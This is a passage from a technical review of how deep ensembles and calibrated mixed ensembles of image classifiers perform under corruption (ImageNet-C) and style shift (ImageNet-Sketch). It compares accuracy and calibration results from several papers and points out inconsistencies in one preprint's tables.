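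- dropout in the last layer only
- variational inference in the last layer, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over samples from those ranges

They used variational inference throughout the network on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, because they found it hard to get working there. They also skipped the automatic search for good training settings they had used on the smaller datasets, so the dropout methods might have done better with a tuned dropout rate.

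The paper shows accuracy and ECE at each severity as box plots, with one box per method covering the 16 corruption types. The ensemble had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. At low severities all the methods had similarly low ECE, and at higher severities the ensemble had the lowest. The numerical tables in the appendix omit accuracy and give quartiles of the other scores over all the corrupted test sets, with the severities combined.

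| Method | Brier, lower quartile | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | ECE (%), lower quartile | ECE (%), median | ECE (%), upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.553 | 0.733 | 0.914 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.551 | 0.726 | 0.899 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.503 | 0.667 | 0.835 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Dropout | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.922 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
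| Last-layer dropout | 0.550 | 0.723 | 0.896 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.590 | 0.766 | 0.938 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

(These Brier scores omit the division by the number of classes, although the paper's formula includes it. With 1,000 classes, the divided score could not exceed 0.002.)

The ensemble has the best score in every column except ECE at the lower quartile, where dropout's is slightly lower. Ovadia and colleagues rank dropout second overall, ahead of temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. Their ImageNet results support that ranking only for calibration. Dropout has a worse Brier score and NLL than the plain network at all three quartiles.

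Temperature scaling changes a network's confidence but not its predicted class, so it can be used to estimate how much of the ensemble's advantage comes from better calibration alone. It lowered the median ECE by 3.0 points and the median Brier score by 0.007, while the ensemble lowered them by 7.0 points and 0.066. If the Brier score fell in the same proportion to ECE for both methods, better calibration would account for about 0.016 of the ensemble's gain in Brier score, or a quarter. This estimate is crude because the relationship between calibration and the Brier score isn't linear, but most of the gain probably comes from ensembles distinguishing the classes better.

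Ovadia and colleagues also considered systems that may decline to answer, measuring accuracy only on predictions whose confidence exceeded a threshold. On images with Gaussian blur at severity 3, ensembles and dropout were more accurate at high confidence than the other methods.

Their advice that five members may be enough is based mainly on CIFAR-10, where ensembles kept improving up to 50 members but gained most from the first five. For ImageNet, they plotted the effect of ensemble size only for the Brier score under Gaussian blur, and the returns also diminished beyond five members. If the formula $B_M=B_\infty+V/M$ holds for these networks, an ensemble of five would have kept about eight ninths of the improvement in the table.

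### How the gain changes as images get harder

Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) report the accuracy of a deep ensemble on ImageNet-C in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on only clean ImageNet images, as a baseline for their own method, the cross-domain ensemble.

| System | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 24.37 | 76.21 |
| Deep ensemble of eight | 21.50 | 70.43 |
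| Cross-domain ensemble of eight | 21.61 | 67.85 |

The deep ensemble's 21.50 is its error on ordinary photographs. Its 70.43 is an mCE, not the share of corrupted images that it misclassified. Multiplying the mCE values by AlexNet's average error of 79% gives an error of roughly 60.1% for the single network and 55.6% for the deep ensemble. (The conversion is approximate, because mCE gives extra weight to the types on which AlexNet does relatively well.)

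The deep ensemble's error rate was 2.9 points lower than the single network's on clean photographs and about 4.6 points lower on corrupted ones. As a share of the single network's error, the reduction was larger on clean photographs (12%) than on corrupted ones (8%). Accuracy fell by about 34.1 points from clean to corrupted images for the ensemble, slightly less than the 35.8 points for the single network.

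Those figures average over all severities. The quartiles from Ovadia and colleagues show how the gain develops as the corrupted sets get harder. Subtracting the ensemble's scores from the plain network's gives:

| Corrupted test sets | Gain in Brier score | As a share | Gain in NLL | As a share | Gain in ECE (points) | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.050 | 9% | 0.238 | 13% | 3.5 | 61% |
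| Median | 0.066 | 9% | 0.466 | 16% | 7.0 | 69% |
| Upper quartile | 0.079 | 9% | 0.644 | 15% | 11.1 | 68% |

All three scores improve by a larger amount on harder images, but the proportional gain in the Brier score barely changes. That gain was higher on clean photographs, where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ten Inception networks improved on one by 0.042, or 13% (on the same undivided scale). The architecture is different, but as with classification error, corruption makes the absolute gain larger and the proportional gain smaller.

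A quartile only approximates severity. Strongly brightened images can be easier to classify than mildly noisy ones, so the lower quartile mixes severities to some extent. The two systems may also reach their medians on different corrupted sets. The evidence for the Brier score and accuracy therefore supports a trend from easier to harder images, but not a precise curve over the five severities.

The share may be smaller because corruption increases the members' errors faster than their disagreements, which would lower the disagreement-error ratio. None of these experiments reported that ratio on ImageNet-C, so this explanation is untested. The absolute gain must also shrink eventually, because an ensemble cannot identify an object once corruption has removed all trace of it from the image. Ovadia and colleagues saw ensembles lose a lead in a different task, predicting clicks on advertisements.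 When they replaced more than 60% of the input values with random ones, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble. The corruptions in ImageNet-C may be too mild to cause such a reversal, since the ensemble is still well ahead of dropout at the upper quartile.

Ensembles improve predictions less on ImageNet-C than on small corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten networks lowered the median Brier score by 30%, from 0.425 to 0.299, compared with 9% on ImageNet-C. As on ImageNet-C, the percentage reduction was smaller on harder data, falling from 32% at the lower quartile of the Brier score to 23% at the upper quartile.

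### One network with more capacity

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether size alone could explain the ensemble's advantage. They trained versions of the plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer). At medium and high severities, these wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

This result comes from CIFAR-10, though it is often relevant to arguments about ImageNet. The main text discusses both datasets together without saying which one the wider networks used, but the caption of the corresponding plot in the appendix identifies it as CIFAR. The networks were 20-layer ResNets, much smaller than ResNet-50. The wider networks were also smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters doubles both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, so each wider network had about four times as many weights as a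 network of the original width, while the ensemble had ten times as many.

Widening a network raises its accuracy on ImageNet-C. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports 40.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 45.0% for one with twice as many filters. This gain of 4.5 points nearly matches the estimated 4.6 points for the ensemble of eight, and the wider network has only about half as many parameters as the ensemble. The figures come from different laboratories and one was converted from mCE, so they can't establish which method is better when the gains are this close. They do show that the result of the CIFAR-10 control doesn't hold on ImageNet-C, and they are consistent with the finding by Abe and colleagues that ensembles lie on the same trend line as single networks.

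The wider network was worse calibrated, however, with an ECE of 15.0% compared with 10.5% for the ordinary one. If both networks are overconfident at every level of confidence, their mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is 51% for the ordinary network and 60% for the wider one. Widening would then have raised mean confidence by nine points and accuracy by only half as much.

Averaging avoids this problem because an ensemble's confidence cannot exceed its members' average confidence. Suppose each member has the ordinary network's accuracy of 40.5% and confidence of 51%, and averaging raises accuracy to 45%. The ensemble's confidence is still at most 51%, so it exceeds accuracy by at most six points. A single wider network may therefore match an ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images but not its calibration, unless another method corrects its confidence.

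### Members that see different versions of the image

The members of a deep ensemble may all depend on details that a corruption destroys. Yeo and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each member a different version of the image, which they call a middle domain. A change of brightness, for example, alters the colours but leaves the edges largely in place, so a member that works from edges may still be right. Their main experiments used seven middle domains, all computed by fixed filters: two kinds of edge map, a greyscale copy, an embossed copy, a blurred (low-pass filtered) copy, a sharpened copy and a wavelet transform. An eighth member received the original colour image.

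The ImageNet-C experiment also used eight members, all ResNet-50 networks, and compared them with the eight in the deep ensemble. Both ensembles simply averaged their members' probabilities. (For other tasks, Yeo and colleagues weighted each member by its estimated uncertainty and trained those estimates on noisy and blurred images. They left out both steps here.)

The two ensembles have the same architecture, the same number of members and almost the same clean error, so neither size nor clean accuracy can explain their difference under corruption. The cross-domain ensemble's clean error is 0.11 points higher, but its mCE is 2.58 points lower. This corresponds to a reduction of about two points in ordinary error, beyond the deep ensemble's 4.6-point reduction. Varying the members' inputs therefore added robustness beyond what retraining the same network from new random weights provided.

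It is less clear that diversity was the cause. Blurring an image removes some of its noise, so the member that works from blurred copies could be more robust to noise than an ordinary ResNet-50 even on its own. The ImageNet comparison has no figures for individual members and no margin of error for any system.

Evidence from another task suggests that no single filter was responsible for the ensemble's robustness. Yeo and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs of rooms, and ranked the members by usefulness under each kind of distortion. The blurred copy helped most against noise, and the sharpened copy helped most against changes of contrast. They then tried a single network that received the original image and all the filtered copies. It was less robust than the ensemble that weighted separate members by uncertainty, which suggests that a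 network given every version doesn't necessarily learn to use the one the distortion affects least. Adding members also kept improving the cross-domain ensemble after the deep ensemble had levelled off.

### Which corruptions gain most

*CORE-STACK+* (Mohammad, 2026), a preprint, proposes a way to combine networks of different architectures. The method discards networks whose predictions duplicate another's, then learns how to weight the rest. The candidates were 14 publicly available networks, including ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXts (a modernised convolutional design). The comparison also includes a deep ensemble of five networks, and the preprint gives separate figures for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

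| System | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network (ConvNeXt-B) | 73.1 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 58.5 | 64.2 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 65.2 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 58.7 |
| CORE-STACK+ (six networks) | 57.8 | 50.9 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 53.5 |

The deep ensemble improved most over the single network on noise, where its score was 7.9 points (11%) lower. Its score was 5.1 points (9%) lower on digital corruptions, and 4.5 points lower on both blur (8%) and weather (7%). CORE-STACK+ also improved most over the deep ensemble on noise, lowering the score by a further 7.4 points.

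Ensembles may gain more on noise than on blur because random specks cause different errors in each member, while blur removes the same fine detail for all of them. This is a conjecture, and the table is weak evidence that the gains rank this way.

The main difficulty is that Mohammad doesn't state the architecture of the five networks in the deep ensemble. The ensemble is only half a point more accurate than ConvNeXt-B on clean photographs (83.6% against 83.1%), yet its mCE is 5.5 points lower. The ResNet-50 ensemble of Yeo and colleagues achieved a similar reduction in mCE, but its clean accuracy also rose by 2.9 points. If the five members are ConvNeXt-B networks, Mohammad's result would be striking evidence that ensembling improves robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy. Otherwise, the difference may come from their architecture rather than from averaging.

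The scores are not standard mCE values either. Mohammad reports using 19 corruption types but lists only 18: the standard 15 plus speckle noise, saturation and spatter, three of the four types that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. The fourth, Gaussian blur, may be the missing nineteenth type. Each mCE in the table also equals the plain average of the four family scores. The digital family has six of the listed types and the others have four each, so a digital corruption counts for less than a noise corruption, whereas the standard mCE weights them equally.

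Some of the figures also conflict with one another:

- The text and abstract put the improvement of CORE-STACK+ over the deep ensemble at 4.2 points, but the table shows 5.2.
- The text describes noise and blur as the families with the largest improvements over the deep ensemble, but weather improved by 4.8 points and blur by 4.4.
- A further column, which Mohammad defines as mCE minus clean error, is correct to within 0.2 points for the single network and the deep ensemble. For CORE-STACK+ it should be 38.9 and the table has 35.7, which makes the new method look better than it is.

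None of these errors directly affects the deep ensemble's figures by family, but they are reason to treat the ranking of families as provisional until another group repeats the comparison with members of a known architecture and the standard 15 corruption types. The overall improvement is easier to accept, since two earlier groups also found that ResNet-50 ensembles improved results under corruption, and the 9% reduction in mCE is close to the 8% that Yeo and colleagues measured.

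### Calibration under stronger corruption

Ensembles differ most from single networks on ImageNet-C in calibration. In the 2019 comparison, the ensemble's median expected calibration error (ECE) was about a third of the plain network's. The gap widened on harder images. From the lower quartile to the upper one, the plain network's ECE nearly tripled, while the ensemble's rose from 2.2% to 5.3%.

Two other experiments on ImageNet-C show the same pattern by severity. *AugMix* (2019) plots a variant of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. This error stayed steady for ensembles from clean images to severity 5, even as classification error rose. It was also steady for networks trained with the AugMix augmentation, so ensembling is not the only way to keep calibration error from rising. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit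 Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested vision transformers, a newer architecture than ResNet. As severity increased, the ECE of a single network rose from 4% to 10%, while that of a four-member deep ensemble stayed at about 1 to 2%.

Part of this improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy, because an overconfident system becomes better calibrated when it is right more often at the same confidence. The median ECE fell by 7.0 points in the 2019 experiment. If accuracy rose by about 4.6 points, as it did for the ensemble of eight, lower confidence accounts for only the remaining 2.4 or so. This estimate combines two experiments and assumes overconfidence throughout, but it shows why the gains in accuracy and calibration should not count as two independent advantages.

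Fitting a temperature on clean photographs takes much less compute than an ensemble, but it achieved less than half of the ensemble's improvement at the median. It did worse on harder images, leaving an ECE of 12.9% at the upper quartile, over twice the ensemble's 5.3%. A temperature chosen on clean images corrects the overconfidence on those images but not the additional overconfidence that corruption causes.

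Deep ensembles' calibration is not always as steady under corruption as it is on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.7% for a deep ensemble on clean images and 20.6% at severity 5. The ensemble's accuracy at that severity was 57.5%, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 78%. It was still the best calibrated of the four methods compared. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark, the deep ensembles of convolutional networks in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* had ECEs above 16%.

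Averaging methods that need less compute than a full ensemble may not improve calibration at all. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) tested BatchEnsemble, an implicit ensemble whose members share most of their weights, on ImageNet and ImageNet-C. BatchEnsemble was more accurate than a single ResNet-50, but its NLL and ECE were no better. Members that share weights may also share their overconfidence, in which case averaging would do little to reduce it.

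## Experiments on ImageNet-Sketch: ensembles under a large change of style

An ensemble can classify sketches more accurately than its best member if its members were trained by different methods. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) averaged the predictions of two versions of CLIP and classified 52.0% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, compared with 48.2% for the better version alone. There is much less evidence than for ImageNet-C. It comes from two pairs of networks, neither of which is a deep ensemble, so it is uncertain how much a deep ensemble would gain on sketches.

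### The overlap between two AlexNets

The first pair is AlexNet and the version of it that Wang and colleagues retuned to rely less on small patches. A rule that always picked a correct network when there was one would raise accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from the retuned network's 13.1% to 15.2%, but it would need to know the answers. A real rule's accuracy depends on how often it chooses correctly on the 2,715 sketches where exactly one network is right. Choosing at random would succeed on half of them, for an overall accuracy of 12.5%, the mean of the two networks' accuracies. The retuned network is right on 1,617 of them, so a rule has to choose correctly on 60% of these sketches to match it.

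Averaging probabilities favours the more confident network. Wang and colleagues list four sketches that the retuned network classified correctly and AlexNet did not, with the confidence of each answer:

| Retuned network (correct) | Confidence | AlexNet (wrong) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stethoscope | 0.66 | Hook | 0.39 |
| Tricycle | 0.93 | Safety pin | 0.51 |
| Afghan hound | 0.89 | Mop | 0.74 |
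| Red wine | 0.60 | Goblet | 0.74 |

Averaging the two networks' probabilities would get the tricycle right, because "tricycle" would average at least 0.46, even if AlexNet gave it no probability, and "safety pin" would average at most 0.29. Averaging would also get the Afghan hound right, by a smaller margin (at least 0.45 against at most 0.42), and very likely the stethoscope. On the last sketch, the mistaken network is more confident, so the ensemble would probably answer "goblet". Wang and colleagues picked these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often averaging would succeed. AlexNet also correctly classified three keyboards that the retuned network mistook for crossword puzzles.

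Averaging can give the right answer even when both networks are wrong, for example when both rank the correct class second, behind different wrong classes. It could therefore score higher than the perfect chooser's 15.2%. Sketches leave some chance of this, because the correct class was among AlexNet's five most probable classes 24.8% of the time, about twice as often as it came first.

These two networks probably make more similar mistakes than members of a deep ensemble would, because the retuned network started from AlexNet's trained weights and had only five more epochs of training, while ensemble members start from separate random weights. The retuned network was right on 82% of the sketches that AlexNet classified correctly.

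One variant of the retuned AlexNet, a single network trained with extra data augmentation, reached 15.0%, nearly as high as the perfect chooser. The augmentation probably included turning patches of the training images grey, as in the paper's experiments on a smaller set of images, which would prevent the network from using colour as a cue in those patches.

### Calibrating a standard and a robust model before averaging

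Training methods that make a model more accurate on shifted data often make it less accurate on ordinary data. Kumar and colleagues wanted to build one system that was accurate on both, without using any shifted data. They paired a standard model, trained in the usual way, with a robust model, trained to rely less on features that predict the class only in the ordinary data.

For ImageNet, both members are versions of CLIP with the same vision transformer. The robust member has no training on ImageNet labels. It chooses the class whose written prompt, such as "photo of an apple", best matches the image, a method called zero-shot classification. The standard member is CLIP after further training (fine-tuning) on ImageNet. Because the members differ in training method, the pair is a mixed ensemble.

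The procedure has three steps:

1. Run each model on held-out ordinary images and measure its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues used 500 images.
2. Find a temperature for each model that makes its average confidence on those images equal to its accuracy. Raising the temperature lowers confidence, so a simple binary search finds the right value.
3. On each test image, divide each model's raw class scores by its temperature, convert them to probabilities and average the two sets.

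As a formula, with $f$ for a model's raw scores, $T$ for its temperature and softmax for the function that turns scores into probabilities,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f_{\mathrm{std}}(x)}{T_{\mathrm{std}}}\right)_y+\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)}{T_{\mathrm{rob}}}\right)_y\right]$$

Calibration has to come before averaging because an overconfident member would otherwise outweigh the other. Temperature scaling never changes the answer of a single network, but it can change the answer of an ensemble. Suppose a sketch shows a teapot, and there are only three classes:

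| | Teapot | Vase | Jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Standard model, uncalibrated | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Standard model, temperature 2 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| New average | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

The standard model still answers "vase" after calibration, but with less confidence, and the ensemble now answers "teapot". (For simplicity, the robust model needs no adjustment here.)

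If both members are overconfident by the same amount, neither dominates and calibration makes little difference. Members of a deep ensemble are roughly equally overconfident, and Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that calibrating them does not help.

Kumar and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for calibrating first. Let $r$ and $s$ be the two models' outputs for an image. If the outputs are independent once the class is known, Bayes' rule gives

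$$P(y\mid r,s)\propto\frac{P(y\mid r)\,P(y\mid s)}{P(y)}$$

If both models are calibrated, their probabilities are the true values of $P(y\mid r)$ and $P(y\mid s)$, and $P(y)$ is constant when all classes are equally common. Under the independence assumption, multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one then gives the true probability of each class, so no other way of combining the two outputs can have a lower error. If the models are not calibrated, the factors in the product are wrong. The independence assumption is also unlikely to hold for two versions of the same CLIP model, so the proof is more useful for explaining the method than for predicting its results.

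In practice, Kumar and colleagues average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because averaging was somewhat more reliable on shifted data. With averaging, the ensemble can still predict a class to which one member assigns a probability near zero, which is very unlikely with multiplication.

### Results on eleven natural shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on eleven shifts that arise naturally, including changes of place in satellite images, new subtypes of animals and changes of style. The averages were:

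| System | Ordinary data, accuracy (%) | Shifted data, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust model | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

On ten of the eleven shifts, including ImageNet-Sketch, the ensemble at least matched the better of its two members. The exception was DomainNet, where the models train on sketches and are tested on photographs, the reverse of ImageNet-Sketch. Averaging the two members' outputs without calibration gave an accuracy of 78.7% on the photographs. Calibration raised this to 86.1%, almost as high as the robust model's accuracy. More than half of calibration's total benefit over the eleven shifts came from DomainNet.

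The uncalibrated results on ImageNet and three of its shifted test sets show how much an ensemble's performance depends on its members and on the combining rule. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects.

| Test set | Standard (%) | Robust (%) | Averaged (%) | Multiplied (%) | Multiplied, tuned weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
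| ImageNet | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 61.9 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 48.2 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 47.9 |

On sketches, averaging gained 3.8 points over the better member and removed 7% of its errors. On ordinary photographs, it gained 0.4 points and removed 2%. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, ResNet-50 ensembles removed a smaller share of the errors on corrupted images than on clean ones.

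The difference probably comes from how evenly matched the members are. They are 7.7 points apart on ImageNet-Sketch, 9.6 on ImageNetV2, 13.3 on ImageNet and 25.1 on ImageNet-R. The ensemble's gain over the better member falls in the same order, from 3.8 points to 1.9, 0.4 and zero. Four test sets and one pair of models are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a much weaker member adds little. A large change of style doesn't guarantee a large gain, since ImageNet-R is also a change of style and the ensemble gains nothing on it.

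The ensemble and the fine-tuned model have almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the ensemble is 11.5 points better on sketches. Most of that difference comes from the zero-shot model, which is already 7.7 points better than the fine-tuned one on sketches. Averaging the two adds another 3.8 points. CLIP's training images may have included sketches, in which case the zero-shot model's advantage comes partly from familiarity with the style.

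### How the balance shifts on sketches

The ensemble gives both members equal weight on every image, but the more confident one has more influence on the answer. After calibration on ordinary photographs, the two members had these average confidences:

| Member | Photographs: confidence (%) | Photographs: accuracy (%) | Sketches: confidence (%) | Sketches: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 40.5 |
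| Robust | 68.1 | 68.4 | 53.2 | 48.2 |

On photographs, the standard model is more accurate and more confident than the robust model. On sketches, the standard model's confidence drops by over 30 points, and the robust model is more accurate and slightly more confident. The more accurate model therefore has more influence on the ensemble's prediction in both cases, even though the ensemble has no information about which images are sketches.

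Even after calibration on photographs, both members are overconfident on sketches, the standard model by about 10 points and the robust model by about 5. Calibration lowered the standard model's ECE on sketches only from 13.3% to 10.1%, and the robust model's from 5.2% to 5.1%. This may be why calibration improved accuracy less here than on DomainNet. The paper's averages imply that it added an average of only about 0.3 points over the three shifted ImageNet sets and iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs.

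The ensemble's own confidence should be closer to its accuracy. An ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the mean of its members', which is 51.9% on sketches. The calibrated ensemble's accuracy is at least 48.2%, so its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 3.7 points.

The less accurate member of an ensemble is sometimes the more confident one. On satellite data from Africa, the standard model was about 6 points more confident than the robust model but 5 points less accurate. The ensemble still did slightly better than either model, because the member that is right can be more confident on many images even when its average confidence is lower.

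Tuning the members' weights on photographs made the ensemble less accurate on sketches. Kumar and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the weight that gave the highest accuracy on ordinary validation images. When they multiplied probabilities, tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1% to 82.7% but lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch from 52.1% to 47.9%, slightly below the robust model alone. The standard model does better on photographs, so tuning on them gives it too much weight for sketches.

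### When a standard member helps and when it misleads

The standard model relies partly on features that may not carry over to new data. Kumar and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **The features are missing.** The standard model then has no preference among the classes, and the ensemble gives the same answers as the robust model.
- **The features are weaker but still point to the right class.** The ensemble is then at least as accurate as either member.
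- **The features point to the wrong class.** The ensemble's accuracy then falls between those of the two members.

Sketches seem closest to the second case. They lack colour, which alone would leave the ensemble level with the robust model. The ensemble did better, so the fine-tuned model must still contribute useful information about outlines or parts. Some features can also mislead, such as the hound's fur, which AlexNet mistook for a mop, but for CLIP the misleading features evidently did not outweigh the useful ones.

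The third case also occurs in practice. Kumar and colleagues tested three datasets whose designers had deliberately reversed a correlation. In one of them, Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water in training, and the test measures accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds on land. The standard model was 60.4% accurate and the robust model 88.1%. Averaging the two without calibration gave 66.9%, far below the robust model alone.

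### Ensembles of two similar models

The CLIP experiment shows that a mixed ensemble can help on sketches, but it does not show how a deep ensemble would perform. On six of the other datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of standard models and pairs of robust models. They left out ImageNet, where the additional models were unavailable or required too much computation. They calibrated all the pairs before comparing them.

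| Pair | Ordinary data, accuracy (%) | Shifted data, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7 | 68.8 |
| Two robust models | 89.7 | 76.2 |
| One of each | 91.8 | 76.5 |

On shifted data, two robust models did almost as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair's advantage was mainly on ordinary data, where it was 2.1 points better.

Of the pairs, two standard models are the most like a small deep ensemble, and adding the second model helped only a little. On the four datasets that allow a direct comparison, it raised accuracy on shifted data by an average of 0.7 points, and on one of them accuracy fell. The pairs differed most on DomainNet, where two standard models classified 57.9% of the photographs correctly and two robust models classified 87.5%. Averaging two models with the same weakness evidently does not overcome a change of style as large as the one from sketches to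 photographs.

A deep ensemble of ImageNet networks may therefore gain little on sketches, but this is an extrapolation from the DomainNet models. Those models started from a pretrained CLIP network, were trained on sketches instead of photographs, and were combined only in pairs.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

An ensemble of two networks runs both on every image. Averaging their weights instead produces one network, which takes no more computation to run than a single member. When the weights come from several fine-tuned versions of the same model, researchers call the result a model soup.

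The guarantees for averaged predictions don't apply to averaged weights. A network's predictions are not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of good networks can produce a bad one. For example, suppose one network's first unit responds to handles and its second to spouts, and another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives two units that each respond to a mixture of handles and spouts, so later layers no longer receive a separate signal for each feature.

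Members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so their units usually don't match. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are more likely to have matching units, which is why model soups use them.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), a concurrent paper by Wortsman and others, also combines a zero-shot CLIP model with a fine-tuned version of it, and the result can do well on both ordinary and shifted data. Kumar and colleagues point out that finding the right mixture may require shifted data, which are not available in advance, and that the method does not directly apply to models with different architectures. Averaging predictions has neither limitation, but it takes twice the computation for each image.

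### Newer rules for combining predictions

*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) aims to improve on a plain average by choosing weights that limit how quickly errors grow as some classes become more common. However, the paper evaluates the method on language models that classify text, and ImageNet-Sketch changes the images rather than the class frequencies.

Kuzin, Isupova and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices*, tested soft Dawid-Skene on ImageNet-C. This method adapts a technique for combining the answers of human volunteers. It estimates a confusion matrix for each ensemble member, which describes what that member tends to predict for each true class. The true classes are unknown, so the method alternates between using the current matrices to estimate the probable class of every image and using those estimates to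 update the matrices.

Soft Dawid-Skene can find the right class even when no member chooses it. On one corrupted CIFAR-100 image, three members chose three different wrong classes, and the plain average was also wrong. Soft Dawid-Skene found the right class because the members' less probable choices matched their usual pattern for that class.

On ImageNet-C, Kuzin and colleagues combined three ResNet-50 networks at a time. These are their results for three corruption types:

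| Corruption | Score (%) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | Accuracy, plain average | 55.0 | 44.9 | 37.6 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| | ECE, plain average | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| | ECE, soft Dawid-Skene | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Fog | Accuracy, plain average | 63.3 | 57.2 | 48.1 | 40.9 | 24.2 |
| | ECE, plain average | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| | ECE, soft Dawid-Skene | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.7 |
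| Defocus blur | Accuracy, plain average | 63.8 | 57.3 | 43.6 | 31.2 | 21.5 |
| | ECE, plain average | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| | ECE, soft Dawid-Skene | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The new rule's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the plain average's at every severity in the table. It did better on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under mild Gaussian noise from 67.4% to 68.9%. ImageNet's larger number of classes may explain the difference, because its confusion matrix has a million entries and the method had only 50 images per class to estimate them.

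The rule had a small effect on calibration, improving it in some cases and worsening it in others. This would make sense if the rule slightly lowers confidence, which helps when the ensemble is overconfident and hurts when it is underconfident.

The earlier finding that ensembles stay well calibrated under corruption also did not always hold for the plain average, which had only three members. Its ECE rose above 11% in the heaviest fog, but under defocus blur it was lowest at severity 5.

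Adding members improved calibration and accuracy more than changing the combination rule did. Under frost at severity 3, soft Dawid-Skene lowered the ECE of a three-member ensemble from 4.1% to 3.4% and left its accuracy at 33.7%. A plain average of five members had an ECE of 2.2% and an accuracy of 34.5%.

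## Comparisons across many models: do ensembles beat the trend of single networks?

Networks that classify ordinary photographs more accurately usually do better on shifted images too. An ensemble has higher clean accuracy than its members, so it should gain something on corrupted images and sketches even if averaging gives no special protection. To test whether it gains more, researchers compare it with many single networks of differing accuracy. In the main study of this kind, Abe and colleagues found that ensembles do about as well on shifted images as single networks with the same clean accuracy. Their evidence is strong for newly collected photographs and weaker for ImageNet-C, and they did not test ImageNet-Sketch.

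### Effective robustness

The method comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. In one example, a first model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's ten-point lead on the standard set shrinks to one point on the shifted set, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

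To measure this, they take the 78 models in their collection that have no special robustness training and use only the standard ImageNet training set. They plot each model's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy and fit a line. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for any clean accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above the line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\right)$$

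Both axes use log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes 1.15 and 90% becomes 2.20. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line in percentages can hold only over a limited range, while log-odds have no limits. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit scale, a similar transformation based on the normal distribution, and finds that the trends are much more precise on either scale than in percentages.

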